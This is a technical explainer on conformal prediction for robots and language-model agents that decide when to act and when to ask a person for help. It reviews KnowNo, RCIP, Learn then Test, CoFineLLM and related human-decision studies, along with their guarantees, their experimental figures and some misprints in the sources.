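If a robot's model gives 0.55 to a wrong action and 0.45 to the right one in every situation, then every right action in the calibration set scores 0.45. The threshold is therefore 0.45, and every prediction set contains both actions, so the miscoverage risk is zero. The robot never makes a mistake if it asks a reliable person which action to take, but it is wrong every time if it takes the action with the higher score. A larger calibration set would not prevent these errors, because the prediction sets already always contain the right action.

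Picking at random doesn't rescue the guarantee either. From a set of two actions, a random choice is right half the time at best.

### KnowNo's results in single-step tasks

Ren and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 on PaLM-2L. Newer models are more capable, so the absolute help rates are out of date. The comparison between ways of building a set is less dated because all the methods used the same model.

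In a simulator, a robot arm faced three bowls and three blocks in different colours. The instructions were ambiguous in one of three ways. Some described an object loosely, calling a bowl a "receptacle". Others left a number open ("a few blocks"), and the hardest left a direction open, asking for a block next to a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind. The target was a success rate of 85%, with 200 trials for each method and each kind of ambiguity. KnowNo competed with five simpler methods:

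- *Simple Set* adds options in order of score until the raw scores sum to the target.
- *Ensemble Set* does the same with the frequency of each answer over 20 differently worded prompts.
- *Prompt Set* asks the language model to write out the set itself.
- *Binary* asks the model whether it is certain.
- *No Help* always acts on the highest score.

KnowNo came closest to the 85% target overall, and the other methods missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. Ren and colleagues then varied the risk limit between 0.25 and 0.01. KnowNo reached a given success rate with fewer questions than Simple Set, and in ambiguous settings the reduction was as much as 24% at some success levels.

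Among the competing methods, Binary compared favourably at certain success levels, but the user can't choose the level, and the person helping gets no list of options. Ensemble Set achieved high success with few questions when the limit was loose, but it needed 20 times as much computation. Sometimes none of its 20 answers was right, so the right action had a frequency of zero and requiring more coverage no longer helped.

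In the second single-step test, a real robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. One instruction mentioned an apple and a bottle of water and then asked the robot to dispose of "it" because "it is rotten". With a risk limit of 0.15, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set until it also planned correctly in 87% of trials, and it then asked for help in 81%. Without help, the robot planned correctly in 62%.

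These figures imply many unnecessary questions. The model's top-ranked plan was wrong in 38% of trials, but KnowNo asked for help in 67%. If the trials were comparable, the robot asked in at least 29% of all situations even though its top-ranked plan was right. This happens because KnowNo applies a single threshold to a model whose confidence scores don't separate right plans from wrong ones very well.

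KnowNo planned 87% of its tasks correctly but completed 76%, and the version without help had the same 11-point gap. Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is that the guarantee assumes the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly and the robot can carry out whatever plan it selects.

### Including the robot's abilities in the calibration

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can execute every plan. The candidates are instead movements that the robot's control policy proposes, ten at a time. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras would see, simulates the result of each movement, and a vision-language model describes each result in words. A second model, the verifier, scores these descriptions against the instruction, along with the answer "none of the above". Conformal prediction sets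 the threshold on the verifier's scores.

If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If the set has several entries, the robot asks a question in words, such as whether the block should go left or right. If "none of the above" is the only entry, it asks the person to steer the arm by hand, and the corrections serve as training data. KnowNo treats every request for help alike, whereas this robot asks for manual steering, which takes more effort from the person, only for tasks it can't do.

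Yuan and colleagues also use a stricter guarantee, that the set contains every suitable option. To get it, they calibrate with the lowest score among those options. If someone says "move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins, both movements are suitable, so the robot asks which bin to use instead of guessing an unstated preference.

Yuan and colleagues had to improve the verifier's scores. In one example, the user wants a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole. When queried directly, the verifier strongly favours that hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, then score the options under each meaning and add up the results. This gives "none of the above" some weight, because the user might be left-handed. The method reached the target coverage with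 relatively few questions. Having the model reason step by step before it reported probabilities often led to a question in nearly every case.

They calibrated on 80 examples with a target of 85% and tested on 40, half of them with ambiguous instructions. The table gives success rates for straightforward instructions first, then for ambiguous ones. The uncalibrated verifier is an earlier system called Forewarn.

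| Task | Uncalibrated verifier | Calibrated, with questions | The same after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 65% / 25% | 60% / 55% | 70% / 65% |
| Cup into a bin | 80% / 50% | 85% / 65% | 90% / 80% |
| Block into a hole | 65% / 40% | 70% / 55% | 75% / 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so one trial is worth five percentage points. Calibration changed the results for straightforward instructions by one trial in either direction. It raised the figures for ambiguous instructions, where an overconfident verifier is most harmful, by 15 to 30 points.

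The guarantee can still hold even though most of the success rates are below 85%, because the table counts only finished tasks. A robot that correctly recognizes that none of its movements will work has responded properly without finishing the task. The theorem concerns what the set contains rather than whether the robot finishes, so the 85% average for the cup task after retraining is weaker support for it than Yuan and colleagues suggest. With only 80 calibration examples and 40 test cases, the observed coverage would also have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points even if everything worked as intended.

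Two assumptions remain, and the first, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the simulated outcomes and their descriptions are correct. The second concerns what happens after the system asks a question. In KnowNo, the person answers by choosing the action. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the answer goes into a rewritten instruction and the verifier runs again until only one option is left, which gives it more chances to be confidently wrong. The theorem, as stated, applies to instructions drawn in the same way as the calibration examples and does not address this loop.

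The approach saved labour. In the cup task, the person intervened at a rate of 0.06 relative to the length of a run, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed.

### How often the robot is wrong when it acts alone

The bound $\alpha$ counts the robot's unaided mistakes as a share of all situations, including those in which it asked. Someone who sees the robot act without asking will want to know what share of *those* actions is wrong. Dividing by the probability of a singleton gives

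$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{acts alone}) = \frac{P(\text{acts alone and wrongly})}{P(\text{singleton})} \le \frac{\alpha}{P(\text{singleton})}.$$

The less often the robot acts alone, the weaker this bound becomes.

KnowNo's kitchen trial shows how weak the bound can be. The upper limits below are calculated from figures reported by Ren and colleagues, but don't appear in their paper. The robot lacked a correct plan in 13% of trials and acted alone in 33%. If all the failures happened when it acted alone, then $0.13/0.33$, or about 39%, of its unaided plans were wrong. The true share is between zero and 39%, because the published totals don't separate these failures from questions that the person couldn't resolve. With GPT-3.5, the robot needed help in 86% of trials to reach the same success rate, so it acted alone in 14%, and the upper limit is $0.13/0.14$, or 93%.

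Ren and colleagues also tested a two-armed robot on deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, someone might ask it to pass the mango without saying which side of the table they were on, which determines the arm to use. The robot planned correctly in 84% of cases and asked for help in 92%. Here the calculation gives $0.16/0.08 = 2$, and a bound of 200% provides no information. In ten trials on the physical robot, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times, but we can't tell from these totals whether it failed in the one trial where it acted alone.

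A calibrated robot can be wrong every time it acts alone. Suppose that in 90% of situations the model gives 0.5 to the right action and 0.5 to a wrong one, and in the other 10% it gives 0.02 to the right action and 0.98 to a wrong one. With a miscoverage limit of 0.15 and a large calibration set, the threshold is 0.5. The robot asks for help in the first group and acts alone in the second, where it always chooses the wrong action. Its coverage is still 90%, above the required 85%.

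If a robot acts alone a third of the time and its designer wants at most 5% of those unaided actions to be wrong, the designer would need a miscoverage limit of about 1.7%. A stricter limit usually produces fewer singletons, though, so the designer would have to recalculate the limit with the new share of singletons. Methods that calibrate the error rate per action taken avoid this recalculation.

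### Singletons in practice

Models are usually right more often when they are confident, so real singletons should be wrong less often than in the worst case. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this from Conformal Social Choice, a system without robots. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer multiple-choice questions and debate them over four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for each answer. The system averages these probabilities and uses split conformal prediction to turn them into a set of answers. If the set is a singleton, the system gives that answer. It passes larger sets to a human expert and flags empty sets for a full review.

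The table compares the worst case with the results from the first round, before the models had seen each other's answers. The first five rows are subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten answer options per question. LogiQA tests logical reasoning and has four options per question. The third column is the limit, 0.05, divided by the second column.

| Questions | Share of singletons | Highest error rate the bound allows | Observed error rate of singletons |
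|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.9% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Physics | 47.8% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Engineering | 26.8% | 18.7% | 3.1% |
| Health | 20.3% | 24.6% | 8.4% |
| Law | 1.5% | no limit | 0% |
| LogiQA | 14.6% | 34.2% | 9.0% |

The observed error rates are far below the worst case, but they are not always below 5%. LogiQA is the clearest example because it has 4,339 test questions. Its sets covered the right answer 95.2% of the time, as intended, but about 57 of the 633 singletons (9%) were wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that their coverage guarantee for sets does not extend to the accuracy of singletons. The perfect result in law is based on only about eight questions.

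Their second warning is about ending the debate as soon as a singleton appears, which is the obvious way to use the system. Each round has its own valid threshold, but this policy chooses the round after looking at the sets. The system can give a wrong answer if that answer is alone in the set in any one of the four rounds. The probability that the right answer is missing in at least one round can be as high as $4 \times 0.05 = 20\%$. Calibrating every round at 0.0125 would bring this limit back to 5%, but would make the sets larger. Wang and colleagues mention such corrections but did not apply them, and they make no coverage claim for early stopping. On LogiQA, the accuracy of newly resolved questions fell from 91.0% in the first round to 81.1% in the last.

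The system is meant to catch cases in which discussion leads the models to the same wrong answer. After four rounds, the three models agreed on a wrong answer in 586 of the 4,158 MMLU-Pro test questions. In 81.9% of these cases, the final set contained more than one answer, so an expert would have seen the question. The expert would also have seen 31.9% of the questions on which the models agreed correctly. The results varied by subject, and in mathematics, where nearly every set contained only one answer, the system flagged only 4 of 35 wrong agreements.

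A much simpler rule, acting only when the highest averaged probability reached 0.95, detected mistakes about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the correct ones. Conformal prediction also provided a coverage guarantee and gave the expert a list of candidates, but the list is not always useful. In law, the final sets contained an average of 6.9 out of ten answers.

### When people choose from the set

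The size of $h$, the person's error rate, depends on why the decision goes to a person. Someone who wants a carrot in a particular bin knows which bin that is. An expert who receives a law question from three language models may not know the answer either, in which case the set serves as advice that can help or mislead them.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial of such advice. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. Some received no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set with the same coverage as the three-answer list. Each combination of task and treatment had 50 participants. Participants could choose an answer outside the set.

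People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-answer lists in all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), and more accurate than people without help. The advantage over the lists was moderate, with accuracy in the emotion task at 59.1% for conformal sets and 55.4% for three-answer lists. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

For the act-or-ask rule, the more important comparison is between the participants' accuracy and the sets' coverage. The conformal sets in the emotion task contained the right answer about 92% of the time, so in roughly a third of all trials the right answer was on the screen but the participant chose something else. With error rates that high, the term $h \times \text{help rate}$ would be much larger than any reasonable $\alpha$. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, more often than the participants' choices. The model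 was also more accurate than participants at classifying names, but not at recognizing objects.

Participants in the trial answered every question, even when the conformal set contained a single answer, so the trial does not directly test the rule. Cresswell and colleagues found that the sets helped most in these single-answer cases, where KnowNo would have acted without asking anyone. The benefit was smaller with larger sets, where a robot would have needed a person's help.

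*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result from a large online experiment. On easy images, people with prediction sets were no more accurate than people who saw the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes less accurate. The sets offered some advantage on images unlike those the model was built for, especially when the sets were small. The two studies may be compatible, because Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw only the model's top answer. In two of their tasks, participants who followed that answer would have outperformed everyone else in the trial.

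In KnowNo, the person must either choose from the set or halt the robot. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,751 participants that tested whether people do better under such a restriction. Participants who had to pick an answer from the set performed better than those who could always overrule it, so on average the restriction prevented more mistakes than it caused.

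Restricting people to a prediction set can cause errors, because someone who would have chosen the right answer unaided must get it wrong if the set omits it and there is no way to refuse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, treat this as a harm in its own right and use conformal risk control to keep it below a limit the user chooses. In the simplest case, people stick to the answer they would have given alone whenever the set contains it. The harm then occurs only if the set omits the right answer, so its probability is at most the miscoverage risk. Lowering that risk requires larger sets, which narrow down the choice less. Using data from two human studies, Straitouri and colleagues found a corresponding trade-off between accuracy and harm.

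Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, question whether people should be shown prediction sets. They find the connection between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals unclear, and they compare sets with calibrated probabilities as a source of information. A set with two members doesn't show whether the model considers them equally likely or strongly prefers one. Participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues saw neither the model's scores nor its ranking, so we don't know how much better they would have done with that information.

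## Limiting requests for help as well as errors

A robot can stay within its limit on miscoverage and still ask far too many questions. When Lidard and colleagues applied KnowNo's rule to the sorting task, with a threshold calibrated for a miscoverage limit of 0.25 and nothing else, the robot asked for help in 98% of runs. They therefore set a second limit, on the *help-rate risk*:

$$R_{\text{help}}(\lambda) = P\big(|C(x)| > 1\big)$$

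This is the help rate over new situations, written as a risk so that designers can calibrate it too. It leaves out empty sets because the carrot robot doesn't ask for help when its set is empty. KnowNo does, so its help rate is $P(|C(x)| \ne 1)$. Neither formula depends on the optimal action, so designers can estimate the help rate from unlabelled situations.

### Why one threshold may not meet both limits

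A set has more than one action exactly when the second-highest score reaches the threshold $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore never increases the help rate, but it never reduces the miscoverage risk either.

Suppose the robot meets just five kinds of case, all equally common, with these invented scores:

| Item | Score of the right bin | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Crab | 0.90 | 0.07 |
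| Broccoli | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Carrot, for someone who wants it with the vegetables | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Carrot, for someone who wants it with the orange things | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Toy orange, which the model mistakes for fruit | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The threshold then determines both risks:

| Threshold | Miscoverage risk | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.18 | 20% | 60% |
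| 0.30 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.45 | 40% | 0% |

A user can have a miscoverage risk of 20% with a help rate of 40%, but cannot keep both at or below 20%, because the help rate stays at 40% until the threshold passes 0.37, and at that point the miscoverage risk jumps to 40%.

The problem with the toy orange comes from the model, and a better model would fix it. The two carrots are harder because they have identical scores but belong in different bins. Unless the robot learns more about the person, it has to ask about both carrots or get one wrong.

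### What temperature adds

A second adjustable parameter can sometimes reach a pair of limits that the threshold alone can't. Lidard and colleagues use the softmax temperature $\theta$. They multiply the logarithm of each intent's score by $\theta$ before rescaling, which amounts to raising the score to the power $\theta$:

$$g_\theta(z) = \frac{g(z)^\theta}{\sum_{z'} g(z')^\theta}$$

Values above 1 sharpen the scores, and values below 1 flatten them. Much machine learning work divides by the temperature instead, which reverses these effects, so anyone reusing a published value should check which convention it follows.

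Temperature never reorders the intents within one situation but, as noted earlier, it can reorder scores from different ones. That affects which sets become singletons. Here are two more invented items, before and after a temperature of 2, which squares every score:

| Item | Original scores | Scores at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, where the first bin is right | 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 | 0.71, 0.29, 0.00 |
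| B, where the second bin is right | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.39, 0.34, 0.27 |

With the original scores, the threshold must be 0.34 or lower to cover B. A threshold that low also includes A's second bin, so the robot asks about both items. At temperature 2, a threshold of 0.30 gives A a set of one bin and B a set of two. Both sets contain the right answer, and the robot asks only about B.

Sharpening helps in this example, but flattening can work better on other data. Lidard and colleagues give an example where flattening helps, but it has a flaw. In one of their two situations, three intents each score one third, and the proposed threshold is 0.35. No score reaches 0.35, so the set is empty and their robot would stop. They count the situation as a success because they assume that the model breaks the tie in favour of the first intent, which is the correct one. The example therefore works only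 if the robot falls back on its top choice when the set is empty, which their stated policy doesn't do.

When several intents lead to the same action, temperature can even change which action ranks first. In the earlier example, with vegetables at 0.25, produce at 0.20, toys at 0.35 and orange at 0.20, the vegetable bin ranked first with a total score of 0.45. Squaring the four scores and rescaling gives the toy bin 0.46 and the vegetable bin 0.39.

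### Testing every pair of settings

The rank argument applies to a single threshold for a model that is already fixed. Suppose the designers calibrate a threshold at each of five temperatures and then keep the temperature that leads to the fewest questions. Each threshold has a valid guarantee, but the designers reused the calibration data to choose among them, so they may have picked a setting that did well on those examples only by chance.

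*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The method works for any risk, including one that rises and falls as the parameters change, but it requires calibration examples drawn independently from one distribution, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability. Lidard and colleagues built Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP) on this method.

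The first step is a grid. RCIP's has 2,000 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 and five temperatures between 0.001 and 10, which makes 10,000 pairs $(\lambda_j, \theta_j)$. For each pair, the *null hypothesis* is the bad news, that the risk exceeds the limit:

$$H_j : R(\lambda_j, \theta_j) > \alpha$$

Rejecting $H_j$ certifies the pair as safe. The evidence is a p-value, the probability of seeing so few losses on the calibration set if the true risk were as high as $\alpha$. Miscoverage is either 0 or 1 for each example, so a pair with $k$ misses among $n$ examples has the exact p-value

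$$p_j = P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le k\big).$$

With 400 examples, a limit of 0.15 and $\delta = 0.01$, a single test passes a pair with up to 43 misses. The Beta calculation gave the same maximum because it uses the same binomial condition.

### The formula for losses between 0 and 1

For losses that can take values between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the *Hoeffding-Bentkus* p-value, which combines two general bounds. With $\hat R_j$ for the average calibration loss, it is

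$$p_j = \min\Big(e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R_j,\,\alpha),\;\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n \hat R_j \rceil\big)\Big),$$

$$h(a,b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

For miscoverage, the second term is the exact p-value multiplied by $e$, about 2.72. This factor reduces the number of misses allowed from 43 to 41. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop the factor when the loss is always 0 or 1, but Lidard and colleagues keep the general formula.

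They also misprint it, in both the published paper and the preprint. Their equation 15 has $\max(\hat R_j, \alpha)$ where the original has the minimum. This would be dangerous in code, because the more often a pair misses beyond the limit, the lower its p-value would be. A pair with 90 misses in 400, or 22.5%, should fail a limit of 15%. The correct formula gives it a p-value of 1, but the printed one gives 0.0004, which would certify it.

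### Testing in a fixed order

Running 10,000 tests, each at a level of 0.01, would create many opportunities to certify a bad pair by chance. The designers want to keep the probability of any false certification below $\delta$. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. With 10,000 pairs, it would permit only 28 misses in 400, so the robot would ask many more questions.

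*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids most of this penalty. The designers order the pairs before looking at the calibration data, then test each in turn at the full level $\delta$ and stop at the first failure. They can certify a bad pair only if the first bad pair in the order passes its test by mistake, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ regardless of how many pairs follow it.

When only miscoverage is limited, at one temperature, the natural order is to test thresholds upward from zero. The tests pass until the 44th miss, so the procedure finds the same threshold as before, rounded down to the grid. This order doesn't work when requests for help are also limited, because at a threshold of zero the robot always asks for help and the first test fails.

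Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points, which share $\delta$ equally. With 20, the number they suggest as an example, each sequence runs at a level of 0.0005 and tolerates 37 misses, moderately fewer than with a single starting point. Stopping at the first failure is essential to their algorithm, but Lidard and colleagues omit it from their formulas for this step, so the original paper is the better source for an implementation.

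The pairs that pass form the surviving set. With probability $1-\delta$, every pair in this set satisfies the limit. The designers can choose any of them, even using the same calibration data, because the guarantee covers all of them simultaneously. The obvious choice is the pair that results in the fewest questions.

### Two limits at once

With limits on both risks, a pair is bad if it breaks *either* of them. The designers compute one p-value for miscoverage and one for the help rate, and they use the larger:

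$$p_j = \max(p_{j,\text{cov}},\; p_{j,\text{help}})$$

If a pair asks for help too often, the larger of its two p-values can be small only when its help-rate p-value is small. Because that p-value is valid, it falls at or below any level $u$ with probability at most $u$. The same reasoning applies to a pair that misses too often, so $\delta$ does not need to be split between the two risks.

In a single test at $\delta = 0.01$, with limits of 0.15 on miscoverage and 0.30 on questions, a pair passes if at most 43 of the 400 calibration sets miss the right action and at most 98 contain more than one action.

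Sometimes no pair survives. Lidard and colleagues mapped this for a simulated driving task by varying the miscoverage limit between 0 and 0.45 and the help limit between 0 and 1. As they tightened both, fewer pairs survived, until none did. When no pair survives, the model may be unable to meet the limits, as with the two carrots, and more calibration data won't help. The calibration set may also be too small, because a pair with a true risk of 14% will rarely pass a test for 15% with only 400 examples.

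Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a version with two limits on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The system could reject an image as unlike its training data or give a set of labels. They allowed it to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to miss the right label in at most 1% of those it accepted. They set $\delta$ to 0.1 and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. A refined version of fixed-sequence testing broke the limits in 10% of the splits, the most that $\delta$ allows, so the procedure was hardly more cautious than it needed to be.

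The same approach can limit the share of *unaided* actions that are wrong, which a bound on miscoverage controls only loosely. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this for a classifier that either gives its top answer or abstains. They compute the error rate only over the calibration examples it answers. That rate can rise or fall as the threshold increases, so a method that relies on monotone losses would not work.

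### The four RCIP experiments

Lidard and colleagues tested RCIP on two simulated tasks and two with real robot arms. They set $\delta$ to 0.01 throughout.

- In *hallway navigation*, two cars start at opposite ends of an arena, with five hallways between them that are each wide enough for one car. The simulated person picks a hallway at random, and the robot predicts the choice ten times per run.
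- In *social navigation*, a robot and a simulated person collect household objects in a cluttered home. The person chooses a new object six times per run, and the robot must keep a metre away.
- *Open-category sorting* is the task with the carrot, with six steps per run.
- *Bimanual sorting* is the single-step task with two arms and five bins.

KnowNo here means calibrating the threshold for miscoverage without adjusting the temperature. Entropy Set acts on the top choice if the scores are concentrated enough and otherwise asks for help. Each cell below gives the share of successful plans, followed by the help rate.

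| Task (target) | RCIP | KnowNo | Simple Set | Entropy Set | No Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway (85%) | 86% / 27% | 87% / 58% | 86% / 54% | 61% / 3% | 59% / 0% |
| Social navigation (85%) | 86% / 0% | 88% / 58% | 86% / 56% | 79% / 38% | 61% / 0% |
| Open-category sorting (75%) | 76% / 87% | 75% / 98% | 76% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 58% / 0% |
| Bimanual sorting (75%) | 75% / 85% | 75% / 93% | 75% / 95% | 94% / 88% | 40% / 0% |

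Compared with KnowNo, RCIP lowered the help rate by 31, 58, 11 and 8 percentage points. These figures from the table are a better guide than the ranges in the text. The published version gives the reduction as 8–58%. In the preprint, Lidard and colleagues claim 5–30% in one place and 8–87% in another, although its tables contain the same figures as the published version.

The reduction in requests for help on the real arms is modest, and a robot that asks for help in 85% of cases has little autonomy. In bimanual sorting, Entropy Set looks better than RCIP because it planned correctly 19 percentage points more often and asked for help only three points more often, though it came with no guarantee. Lidard and colleagues also carried out 30 of the bimanual scenarios on the physical robot, where RCIP completed 67% and KnowNo 60%, a difference of two runs.

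These rows compare the methods at similar coverage and do not really test the guarantee. A rule that must stay within a limit of 0.15 for 99% of calibration sets can allow only about 41 misses in 400, so its average success should be near 90%. RCIP succeeded 86% of the time in both simulated tasks, which suggests that Lidard and colleagues chose settings to match the target, and they say they held miscoverage fixed to compare the other measures.

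In the hallway, the robot using RCIP asked for help less often when it had a better prediction model, as one would hope. As the success rate without help rose from 59% to 68% and then to 100%, RCIP's help rate fell from 27% to 4% and then to zero. Its success rates were 86%, 87% and 100%.

However, the middle case raises a question about the measurements. A run without questions follows the model's top choices, as No Help does, so asking can add successes only in runs where the robot asks. Questions in 4% of runs therefore can't raise the success rate by 19 points, but questions in 4% of steps could, because each run has ten steps. In open-category sorting, the reported help rate is higher per step (93%) than per run (87%), which is impossible for runs of equal length if one question is enough for a run to count. The comparison between methods may still hold, but the absolute help rates are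 uncertain.

### The robot that never asked

In social navigation, RCIP succeeded in 86% of runs without asking for help, while acting on the top choice alone succeeded in 61%.

The difference cannot come from asking for help. Lidard and colleagues report a help rate of 0.00 both per step and per run. Even if up to 0.5% of steps included a request for help and the rate was rounded to zero, at most 3% of runs would include one, since each run has six steps. The remaining 22 percentage points or more must come from different choices made without help.

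Changing the threshold alone can't change which action is chosen, because the only member of a singleton is always the action with the highest score. Changing the temperature alone can't either if each intent has its own action. Within the method, the remaining explanation is that temperature was combined with summed scores. Several objects in this task may be in the same room and so share a destination, and rescaling can change which destination has the highest total. Lidard and colleagues don't discuss the jump in unaided success.

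If that explanation is right, the "No Help" baseline is unfair. A robot that followed the rescaled, summed scores without any prediction set would have done about as well as RCIP, because RCIP almost always did the same thing. The row may show that the original way of ranking destinations was poor. It is weak evidence that calibration can remove the need for questions, and the 58-point saving, the largest in the paper, depends on this row. The hallway result is safer to cite.

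### Training the model to ask less

RCIP adjusts how the model's scores are used without changing its parameters. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, change the model itself so that calibration produces smaller sets. Their robot follows instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" in a small grid world, choosing among six actions at each step.

They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, which rewards high scores for right actions. For one training example, the penalty is

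$$\mathbf{1}[\text{score}(a^*) \ge \lambda] \cdot \max\big(0,\; \text{score}(\text{best wrong action}) - \lambda\big).$$

It applies only when the set contains the right action and at least one wrong one, so the model has to learn to include the right action before it is trained to exclude the strongest wrong one. Because the scores change during training, Wang and colleagues recalculate $\lambda$ at regular intervals on a calibration set. They replace the first factor with a smooth curve because training needs a gradient.

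Gemma3-1B, a small language model, was fine-tuned on 4,000 missions and evaluated on 400 others, with a coverage target of 95%. Before fine-tuning, every prediction set contained all six actions. The table's last column shows the share of missions that the robot planned without asking a question.

| Model | Average set size | Help rate per step | Coverage | Missions without questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
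| Before fine-tuning | 6.00 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.14 | 12.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| With the penalty | 1.11 | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in requests for help. The penalty lowered the help rate by another three percentage points, removing about a quarter of the remaining requests. An older loss function designed to shrink prediction sets, which lacks the ordinary training term, never brought the help rate below 100%. Wang and colleagues explain that the untrained model gave wrong answers high confidence, so the older loss provided almost no gradient for training.

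The model trained for 95% also triggered fewer help requests at other targets. With the penalty, the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0% at a target of 85%, and from 7.2% to 4.4% at 90%. At 96%, it fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%, so the benefit shrinks where help requests are most frequent. On 80 missions in a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6.0%. Coverage there was 98.1%, even though the threshold came from the original environment.

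Coverage was 97%, far above the 85% target, although split conformal prediction with 400 examples should land close to the target on average. At that target, the average set size was 1.010 and the help rate was 1.0%, so there could be no empty sets unless other sets were larger to compensate. The coverage and average set size would both make sense if the robot acts on its top choice whenever no action reaches the threshold. The help rate would then be low partly because some guesses happened to be right.

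Fine-tuning gives no guarantee about the help rate, but designers can fine-tune first and then use Learn then Test to test pairs of settings against both limits. They would need fresh calibration examples for these tests, because the training procedure has already used the first set to adjust its threshold.

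## Plans of several steps

A robot's miscoverage limit applies at each step of its plan, and the limits add up. With a limit of 3% per step, as many as 15% of five-step plans can miss an optimal action somewhere. If every step misses at the full 3% rate, the share is 15% when no plan contains more than one miss, about 14% ($1-0.97^5$) when the steps are independent, and 3% when the misses all fall in the same plans. The per-step limit alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

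Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coin flip in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of how to judge when agents built on language models are reliable. A single flip decides whether each of a plan's two steps succeeds, so each step succeeds half the time. The plan also succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but it never succeeds if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Multiplying the two steps' success rates gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases.

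A designer could calibrate each of five steps separately at 3% miscoverage, which keeps the chance of at least one miss in the plan within 15% however the misses are distributed. But this makes the sets larger than necessary when misses cluster in a few hard plans.

Pooling all the steps into one large calibration set would not work either, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Once the carrot is in the orange bin, the next picture of the table shows it there. Steps from one run also share the same person and sorting rule, so they are not exchangeable with steps from other runs. After a wrong action, the robot may face a table unlike any in the calibration set.

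### One threshold for whole plans

Ren and colleagues treat a whole run as a single calibration example. It consists of the situations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the right actions $a_1^*, \dots, a_T^*$, where each situation is the one the robot reaches after taking all the earlier right actions. The plan's score is the score of its least confident correct step:

$$\text{score}(\text{plan}) = \min_{t}\ \text{score}(x_t, a_t^*)$$

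The designers apply the usual calibration rule to the $n$ plan scores and obtain one threshold $\lambda$. In a new run, the robot uses it at every step:

$$C_t(x_t) = \{a : \text{score}(x_t, a) \ge \lambda\}$$

The rank argument needs only the runs to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

Strictly, calibration gives a guarantee for a set of whole plans, namely those whose lowest step score reaches $\lambda$. The robot can't compute this set when it starts, because it hasn't yet seen the later situations. Fortunately, it doesn't need to. For any plan $(a_1, \dots, a_T)$,

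$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{the whole-plan set contains the plan} &\iff \min_t\ \text{score}(x_t,a_t) \ge \lambda \\
&\iff \text{score}(x_t,a_t) \ge \lambda \text{ for every } t \\
&\iff a_t \in C_t(x_t) \text{ for every } t.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of the whole-plan set. The second holds because a minimum reaches $\lambda$ exactly when all its terms do, and the third is the definition of the set at each step. The step-by-step sets therefore contain the right plan exactly when the whole-plan set does, and both have the same miscoverage risk. An average score would not split into a separate condition for each step, because strong later steps that the robot can't see yet could offset a weak first step.

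Lidard and colleagues use the same construction, with the summed scores of all intents that lead to an action.

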